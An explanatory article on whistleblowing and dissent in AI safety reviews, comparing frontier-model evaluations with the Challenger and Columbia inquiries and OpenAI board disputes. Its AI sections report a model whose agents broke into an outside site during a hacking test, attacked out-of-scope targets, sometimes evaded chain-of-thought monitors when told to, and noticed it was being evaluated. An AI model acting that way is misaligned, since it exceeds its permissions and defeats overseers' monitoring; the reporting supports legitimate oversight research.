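# Whistleblowing and individual dissent in safety reviews of AI developers

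## What is a safety review of an AI developer, and who can dissent from it?

A safety review is any formal examination of whether an AI system or its developer is safe enough. The developer, a contracted outsider, a regulator or a legislature may carry it out. Companies that build AI do most of the safety testing of their own systems. The few that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, decide whether their safeguards are adequate and publish a report of the results. Outside organisations get some access, and a few governments now run their own tests or demand reports.

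People close to these reviews sometimes believe that the conclusion is wrong or that the published account omits something important. Some argue the point with a manager, while others resign, talk to a journalist or go to the authorities. The public depends on them more than it might in other industries because so little of the evidence is public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in what companies disclose about their safety practices and pre-release testing. It recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and third-party testing as remedies.

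### One model's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model whose cybersecurity abilities the company rated "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI began assessing Astra internally, well before release. Its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. That summer the company was also dealing with an incident in which its AI agents, during a test of hacking skill, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training for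 two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that news of the slowdown first came from OpenAI.

Employees design the internal tests, run them and read the raw output, so a review's findings depend a good deal on their choices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser-engine flaws. The testers suspected that some of those flaws were in its training data, so they built a second set from flaws disclosed later. The card also describes a trial in which the model broke into a web browser after 29 hours. Experts then determined that the copy under attack lacked some of the commercial version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break into that version. No outsider could have reconstructed these details if the testers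 had not recorded them. The company sensibly withheld the browser's name and the method of attack, because the holes may still be open. Setting pass marks also takes judgement. OpenAI describes setting a threshold as difficult for several new biology tests, and it settled on provisional figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

The results then go to a committee. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Both worked from an internal Safeguards Report. The public version is a summary that leaves out details that might help an attacker, and it need not record whether a member of the group argued against release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of twelve developers and often could not tell who held the final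 decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written policies, and actual practice may be better or worse.

A system card is a report that a developer writes and publishes with a model, describing the model's safety tests and their results. The developer chooses what to include. The Astra card is more than advertising, since its opening summary includes a finding that plainly worries the company (on monitorability, below). OpenAI also revised the card after publication and logged the changes. On 9 September it removed a comparison chart, saying this was to reduce confusion, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Readers can see the log, but they can't check the raw results behind either version.

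External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that get access to test models or investigate incidents. They see the raw output of their own tests but seldom that of the developer's tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It found that the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least twenty business days of access, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluator METR. OpenAI puts summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and supports fuller reports after a "confidentiality and accuracy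 review". Such a review can keep attack methods from being published, but it also gives the company a say over its assessor's text. OpenAI did publish Apollo's reservations about its Astra results.

Government testers work under similar limits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises and tested whether it would attack outside targets that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute ran out of time for part of its programme and declined to make any claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. In the United States, a government centre called CAISI has a similar role in testing models before release,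 according to a Royal Australian Air Force briefing.

After an accident, the developer again writes the first account. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The European code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days and requires the report to include an analysis of the root cause. Kodama and Chen point out that the California rules do not count deceptive behaviour as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. When a developer testifies before a legislature or an inquiry, someone else picks the questions, but the company still holds the logs until it hands them over. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stated, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have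 prevented it. That may well be right, but an outsider would need OpenAI's systems and records to check.

### Chain of thought and monitorability

Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually a second AI model, can read it and flag signs of misconduct. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing from its chain of thought, and it falls when the text leaves out reasoning that matters. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left out the evidence a monitor needs. In tests where staff told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still released it because in other tests it was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. Monitors that could also see the model's actions were much better at detecting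 sabotage than those that read only the chain of thought, but OpenAI regards monitoring as an extra protection, not a substitute for a well-behaved model.

The cause of Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that outside safety experts were alarmed by Astra's design, in which part of the network processes the same material repeatedly before producing text. They feared that such designs would sooner leave people unable to monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI's researchers are still looking for the cause, but are "quite confident" that it is not the design. Settling this would probably require comparing training runs that only OpenAI has.

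### Whistleblowing and other forms of dissent

Most researchers use the definition of whistleblowing in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the American management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. They defined it as the disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. The recipient can be inside the organisation, and most whistleblowers report there first. The practice need not be illegal, which matters a great deal for AI. Legal protection is a separate question that depends on what the whistleblower reports, who she is and whom she tells.

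A whistleblower is a present or former insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. A dissenter is anyone who disputes the conclusion of a safety review, with or without disclosing confidential information. Most dissent is not whistleblowing. A tester who argues in a meeting that a pass mark is too lenient is doing her job. If her managers bury the result and she takes it to a director or the state attorney general, she becomes a whistleblower. The distinction is not always this clear, and a company that wants to hear bad news has good reason to address dissent before it leads to whistleblowing.

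Resigning in protest makes the disagreement public but may reveal very little about it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning advanced systems with human intentions, left in 2024. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI forms a new safety team led by CEO Sam Altman*, he had constantly disagreed with senior executives over priorities, and complained that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This is an insider's judgment of the company's direction, but it does not identify a particular test or decision that an outsider could check.

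Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential material, often anonymously and often to the press. A leak may be whistleblowing if it informs someone who can act about a danger, but people also leak product plans or gossip. Outside critics can make their case without confidential material. For example, the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* disputes OpenAI's reading of its own evidence, including the claim that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

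Reporters do not always keep these categories apart. Forkast wrote of "significant internal dissent" over Astra after two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly expressed deep concern about its monitorability. But OpenAI had reported the decline in monitorability in the opening summary of its own system card. Employees who express concern about a finding their employer has published are not obviously opposing it, and on those facts neither man was a whistleblower.

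### What each kind of dissenter can know

An employee on the relevant team can see the most. She can read the raw transcripts, and she knows which tests colleagues dropped and how the draft changed before the final version. Her knowledge may also be narrow, because a large company divides the work and restricts access to its most sensitive models. She may not know what the leadership heard before it decided. Contracts can also limit what she may repeat, a central complaint of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter from AI company staff.

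A former employee is freer to talk, at least in principle, but her inside knowledge ends on the day she leaves. If the company fixes the problem a month later, she may never hear of it.

Board members can demand answers from the chief executive and may hear about disputes that never reach the testing staff. However, they mostly see what management has prepared for them, and few are likely to read test logs.

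Contracted evaluators have hands-on experience of the model and some distance from the company, but what they can see depends on the terms of access. Apollo's team, for example, could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5, on how often each showed awareness of being tested. Evaluators also see little of the deliberation that follows their reports. They are not members of the organisation in Near and Miceli's sense, so their complaints do not fit neatly within that definition of whistleblowing.

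An outside expert works from system cards, published research and what she can learn from using the released product. She can compare companies, which few insiders can do, and she has no job at the developer to lose. But when a system card has a gap, she cannot tell whether the developer left out a bad result or had no result to report.

### Why AI differs from fraud or pollution

Someone who believes that an AI model is unsafe often has no statute to cite and no test that others can repeat. An accountant who finds false invoices can cite a statute, and a chemist who suspects a factory of polluting a river can test a water sample and have any competent laboratory repeat the test.

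Many of the feared harms involve no breach of existing law. For example, no general rule forbids a company from releasing a model whose reasoning has become harder to follow. SB 53 has narrowed this gap, since a large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But violations are hard to show. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the companies' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. An employee who is convinced that a release is reckless may therefore be unable to identify a commitment the company has broken.

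A few private companies hold most of the evidence. To estimate how Astra would behave in use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 cases of serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for its predecessor. Astra also showed signs of treating the task as a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, against 2.8% for the older model, so it may have behaved better than it would in ordinary use. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded those replays. Nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis, so outsiders have to take both the count and the correction on trust.

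Opening the files would be of limited help, because few outsiders could interpret them. When UK AISI's staff read Astra's raw reasoning, they could generally follow it, but it was compressed and contained more unclear phrases than before. They expected that knowing the context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, would clarify some of these phrases but not others. UK AISI's staff were specialists with official access, whereas a judge or legislator reading the same transcript would probably need an insider to explain it, and that insider may work for the company whose conduct is in question.

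## Why did individual dissent succeed in the Challenger inquiry?

The best-documented case of insiders correcting an official safety inquiry is the Challenger investigation. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to find out why. Its members depended on NASA and on Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, to explain the hardware and the decision to launch. NASA's first accounts left out that Thiokol had initially advised against launching. The commission learned this within two weeks of the accident because a Thiokol manager corrected a NASA witness.

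### A known weakness in the boosters

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas. When the booster fired, the pressure bowed its walls outward and opened the joints slightly, so the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. According to Physics Today, two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, urged a redesign as early as 1977. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning it had no dependable backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle. The shuttle kept flying, and on some flights gas eroded the rings or got past the first one and left soot behind it, which engineers called blow-by. The worst case came in January 1985, on the flight with the coldest O-rings so far, at about 53°F (12°C).

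Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the O-ring seals, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, on 31 July 1985. He warned that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a team dedicated to the problem. Thiokol set up a task force, but some of its members grew frustrated with the slow progress. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the task force did not report to the NASA managers who ran the shuttle programme. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings.

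Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had formally restricted launches because of the seals and then waived the restriction six times in a row. He testified that everyone at NASA knew of the concern. The commission found no sign of this in the readiness record, but accepted that neither Mulloy's level of management nor Thiokol's executives had thought the risk was critical.

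### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted a freezing night in Florida. Thiokol's engineers calculated that the O-rings would be at 26 to 29°F by launch time. That evening, in a teleconference of about thirty people, Lund presented NASA with the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

Boisjoly expected the first ring to seal within 170 milliseconds of ignition, before the joint had opened far. But he argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the ring would take longer to seat, and by then the second ring might not hold either. He compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He couldn't quantify the danger when asked. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which made the link with cold look doubtful. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware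 from both flights and that the damage from the cold one was much worse.

NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation against launching, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. They had a technical reason to reconsider, because in tests an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth-inch cut in it. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, went through the sketches and photographs again until it was clear they were persuading nobody. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. In an account on the Online Ethics Center website, Boisjoly recalled that Mason had first asked, in a low voice, whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Four executives decided in favour of launch. Mason and Lund remembered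 the discussion as calm and rational.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, the company ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not do so. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager at the time, makes the same point in The Public's Radio's *40 Years After Challenger*, saying that proving a launch unsafe means showing that it will fail.

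Boisjoly accepted that managers were entitled to overrule him and did not take his objection further. At NASA, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to report the dispute to more senior officials, so those with final authority approved the launch without knowing about it. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead had they known all the facts. There is some reason to doubt that judgment, which was made in hindsight. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a book on the decision by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that staff at both organisations had gradually come to regard damaged O-rings as normal, mostly while following the rules. More senior managers might have found the usual reassurances just as convincing.

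### McDonald corrects a NASA witness

On 9 February The New York Times published an article based on leaked NASA documents about the O-rings. One was a July 1985 memo in which Richard Cook, a budget analyst, reported engineers' worries to his superior. Rogers called a closed session for the next day, where Michael Weeks, a senior NASA official, advised the commissioners to discount Cook's memo heavily because Cook worked in finance and had only just joined the agency when he wrote it. Weeks recommended a more careful memo by an experienced engineer. He had a fair point about Cook's expertise, but the problem Cook reported was real.

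Sally Ride, the physicist and astronaut, asked whether NASA had any internal documents about O-rings at low temperatures. Mulloy said he knew of none at Marshall. He disclosed the teleconference and said Thiokol had pointed out that the launch would fall outside its experience. He then told the commission that everyone had concluded there was no problem and that Thiokol had confirmed this in writing. He did not mention that Thiokol had first recommended against launching.

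Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, was listening to NASA's testimony. He had taken part in the teleconference from the Kennedy Space Center, where he refused to sign the approval to launch. In LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald*, he recalls thinking that the testimony was "about as deceiving as anything I ever heard". According to the transcript, Mulloy told Rogers, the chairman, that McDonald wanted to make a point, and McDonald then said that Thiokol had recommended not launching below 53°F. Rogers asked him to stand up and repeat it more loudly.

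Later accounts are more dramatic. In one, in The Commercial Dispatch, McDonald walks down from the back of the room unprompted, and it is Ride who asks him to repeat himself. A transcript is better evidence of who said what, though it can't show where McDonald was standing or how he got Mulloy's attention.

McDonald's correction was also narrower than popular accounts suggest. He readily agreed that Thiokol had changed its mind. He could not say what the executives in Utah had discussed because he had been in Florida, and Rogers warned that anything he said about it would be hearsay. The commission therefore called the people who had been in the room. Four days later, at the Kennedy Space Center, it swore in nine Thiokol witnesses, including Boisjoly and Thompson. As far as Mulloy knew, nobody had recorded the teleconference, so the commissioners asked for every participant's notes. McDonald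 had kept his, along with the charts Thiokol had faxed that night.

The story then quickly became public. Rogers announced that at least three key NASA officials had not known engineers still wanted a delay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Officials Not Told of Safety Questions* (1986). Two NPR journalists were the first to describe the engineers' last-minute efforts in detail, according to the network's *Challenger at 40*. McDonald testified under oath at a public hearing on 25 February.

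### How Feynman reached the O-rings

Another commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, claimed much less credit than he gets in popular accounts. These accounts, such as Nautilus' *How Richard Feynman Found the Root of the Challenger Disaster*, give him most of it. In a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, Feynman (1987) described how engineers at the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory briefed him before the commission first met. The second line of his notes recorded scorched O-rings. At NASA a few days later, Weeks showed him a list of recommendations, which included a warning that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" and a statement that it was safe to continue flying.

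Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the commission, gave Feynman the idea of looking at cold, as Feynman later told an audience. Kutyna telephoned him on 9 February, said that he had been working on his carburettor, and asked what cold does to rubber seals. Feynman answered that they stiffen and lose their resilience.

Neatorama's *An Oral History Of The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* (2016) introduces an oral history for which Kutyna told Popular Mechanics that Ride had silently handed him a NASA sheet as they walked together. The sheet listed temperatures beside the resilience of the O-rings. He kept this quiet until after her death in 2012 because the people at NASA who had given it to her could have lost their jobs. This account relies on Kutyna's memory thirty years later, but it fits well with Ride's question in the closed session about low temperatures.

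emptysqua.re's *Who Discovered Why The Challenger Exploded?* concludes that the discovery was Ride's, not Feynman's. This corrects one omission and makes another. Thiokol's engineers had already tested how slowly cold O-rings recovered their shape, and they had cited those results the night before the launch. Ride, Kutyna and Feynman found a way to make the engineers' knowledge public without exposing the people who had supplied it.

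At a televised hearing on 11 February, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a small clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. When he took it out and released it, the rubber did not spring back for at least a few seconds. Viewers with no engineering training could see that a seal which needs to respond within a fraction of a second would have trouble at 32°F.

The experiment could not show that a joint had leaked on Challenger, or that cold was the only cause. Other factors mattered, such as holes in the protective putty and the size of the gap, and the commission needed photographs, wreckage and laboratory tests to establish what had happened. The experiment also did not show who had objected to the launch.

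The Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Launch Was Warned About Cold* reports that when other commissioners began to ask about cold, Rogers cut them off and deferred the subject to a session closed to the press. His motive was reasonable, since he wanted to question the people who had made the decision. But the film of the ice water was already being sent to the evening news.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

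Feynman wrote a separate report on how NASA judged risk, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones.

If every flight has the same chance of loss, *p*, and flights are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 100 flights, the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 implies one expected loss and about a 63% chance of at least one. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 implies about a 0.1% chance. Feynman noted that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

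NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986, so the full record is an imperfect test of the earlier estimates, but no plausible adjustment would make the managers' estimate credible.

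Feynman began with the record of solid-fuel rockets, for which a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps slightly lower than 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials objected that these rockets were unmanned, and that a manned vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

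The engineers in Feynman's account disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's managers, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, claimed 1 in 100,000. The familiar contrast between engineers and managers is therefore a simplification, although the managers' estimate was the most optimistic in every comparison.

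Feynman also attacked the reasoning that had reassured managers on the eve of the launch. On the cold flight of January 1985, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if it was cut as deep as its full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Even if the bridge stays up, its design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not designed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

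Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence but did not choose between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. But he rated NASA's checking of the shuttle's flight software very highly.

Rogers did not want Feynman's report in its original form. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he complained that Feynman was "a real pain in the ass" and tried to get him to soften the report, hoping to spare NASA from budget cuts. Feynman refused and threatened to resign if the commission left it out. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), he says he threatened to withdraw his signature. Either would have embarrassed a presidential commission whose best-known scientist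 had just given a demonstration on national television. The commission printed the text as Appendix F in the second volume of its report.

### Expertise, access and visibility

Three conditions help explain why these dissenters changed the official account: they had the expertise to read the evidence, access to it, and enough visibility to make their findings hard to suppress. Few of them met all three alone. Cook got visibility from the Times but lacked the expertise to answer Weeks. Feynman had expertise and fame but relied on others for access. McDonald had the charts and understood them, and on 10 February he was in a room with people who could summon witnesses and demand documents. Boisjoly had known more about the seals than any of them for months, but on the night before the launch his only listeners were people who disagreed with him and colleagues who could not overrule them.

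NASA's next fatal accident is a useful test. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August, Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, helped lead the team assessing the damage. He and his colleagues had the expertise and access to the launch film and computer analysis. They wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing in orbit, and Rocha emailed a manager to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

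Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped a request for pictures that was already on its way to the defence department. She had asked around and found nobody who said they needed them, but she had not spoken to Rocha's team, which had made its request through a different part of the organisation. Rocha drafted an angry email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its seven crew members.

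Rocha most obviously lacked visibility, since nobody outside the programme knew that engineers wanted the pictures. His access was also incomplete, because although he could see everything NASA had collected, the decisive evidence was a photograph nobody had taken. He needed more attention from senior managers to get it. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe before they could have the pictures, which put them in much the same position as Boisjoly in 1986. Even with the pictures, any attempt to rescue the crew would have been difficult and dangerous.

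After the Columbia accident, the investigators published Rocha's emails. They also fired a piece of foam at a wing panel in front of cameras, and it tore a hole about 16 inches across. This experiment was far more realistic than Feynman's glass of ice water and left little room for argument about what foam could do. In both cases, dissent failed to prevent the accident but corrected the inquiry afterward, when seven deaths had already drawn the world's attention. NASA has since adopted a formal process for dissenting opinions, which Rocha did not have in 2003.

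### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

Thiokol demoted McDonald after he spoke to the commission. Members of Congress responded with a resolution threatening to bar the company from future NASA contracts, according to LAist. Thiokol then promoted him to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. He stayed at the company until he retired in 2001.

Boisjoly fared worse. He said managers cut him off from the redesign work and that colleagues and neighbours, many of whom depended on the company for their living, shunned him. He went on sick leave in 1986 and did not return. He sued Thiokol, but a court dismissed his claims. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he lectured on engineering ethics for much of his later life.

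Thiokol did not accept that it had punished McDonald or Boisjoly for speaking. Its representatives told a congressional committee in 1986 that the company took pride in the employees who had testified, and they named both men.

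## What have insiders revealed that AI developers' own accounts left out?

Insiders at AI developers have mostly had to tell their side in podcasts, social media posts, anonymous interviews and Senate hearings, often months after the event. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, could summon everyone who had been in the room at Thiokol and ask for their notes. The closest AI insiders have come to cross-examination was in the spring of 2026, when several former OpenAI leaders testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

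Most of the well-documented cases concern OpenAI. None of its competitors has had such a public break between its board and its chief executive, followed by a trial, so the larger number of documented cases doesn't show that OpenAI behaves worse than they do.

### What OpenAI's directors learned late

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit board that governed OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with its directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no examples (Fortune, 2023). Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and on 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire him. A senior employee told Semafor that staff had heard repeatedly that the dispute was not over AI safety but had not been told what it was about.

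Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, explained her vote in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. According to Fortune (2024), she said that he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports her claim that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. It also reports her claim that he often gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

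The ChatGPT charge is the best known but probably not the most serious. Toner later told the Senate that the researchers who built ChatGPT saw it as "just one stop along a road", and a chief executive who shared that view might not have thought the launch worth a board discussion. If Toner's account is right, the repeated errors about safety processes are harder to explain innocently, because the board existed to check management on such matters. She did not say publicly which processes she meant. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues".

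The directors also learned late that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. As Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in the long briefing she had just attended.

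A version of this story had surfaced in June 2024 and attracted little attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had risked his equity to speak, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint and warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. The story became much more credible after a director and named employees described what they knew.

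### An investigation with no confidential channel

Altman agreed to an independent investigation as part of the deal for his return. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the directors who had dismissed Altman.

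WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its discretion. But it also found that the directors had moved too quickly to hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

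Safety could still have played a part in the dispute despite that last finding. A director may be unable to rely on what the chief executive tells her about safety checks without objecting to any particular product. Toner's account and WilmerHale's finding can therefore both be true, but someone who read only the summary would not learn that her complaint was partly about the accuracy of safety information.

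Outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the firm pursued that complaint, because OpenAI did not release the full report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. OpenAI said many employees cooperated, but Altman was already back in charge, so anyone who criticised him and wanted to stay was taking a risk. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors when the review ended, too late to help this investigation.

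Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the review. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some directors said that continuing doubts might require another investigation.

### What former leaders said under oath

Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that jurors heard from Toner and McCauley.

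The evidence most relevant to safety review came from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024 and briefly ran the company after Altman's dismissal. In a video deposition shown on 6 May, Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

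Her answer shows what she believed, and she was well placed to know. It does not prove that the model escaped review or that Altman knew the claim was false, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

Murati's testimony also helps with an older disagreement about executives' complaints against Altman. Toner said in 2024 that executives had brought serious complaints about him to the board and that some later tried to minimise them. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* took this to mean Murati, who had played down her concerns in public. Under oath, she said Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her and others. She had still wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. This makes it less likely that she slanted her testimony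 to justify his removal, though she now runs a competing company.

The same newspaper reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified about the board's concern over the ChatGPT launch. McCauley testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for the board to do its job. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she also said that Altman had lied to another director about whether she wanted Toner removed. The article lists the release in India among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

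Altman also testified, and accused Musk of wanting to profit from OpenAI and control it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, to attack Altman's credibility. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift from its non-profit origins, and the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors about safety.

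### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike that would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Such research needs a lot of computing power, or compute, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", but he gave no figures. Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by telling remaining employees he was counting on them to change the company's culture. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work.

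Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Most of Kahn's sources thought access had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but one said the shortage had existed from the start.

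OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and promising to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They argued for rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That view is defensible, but they did not say how much compute the team had received.

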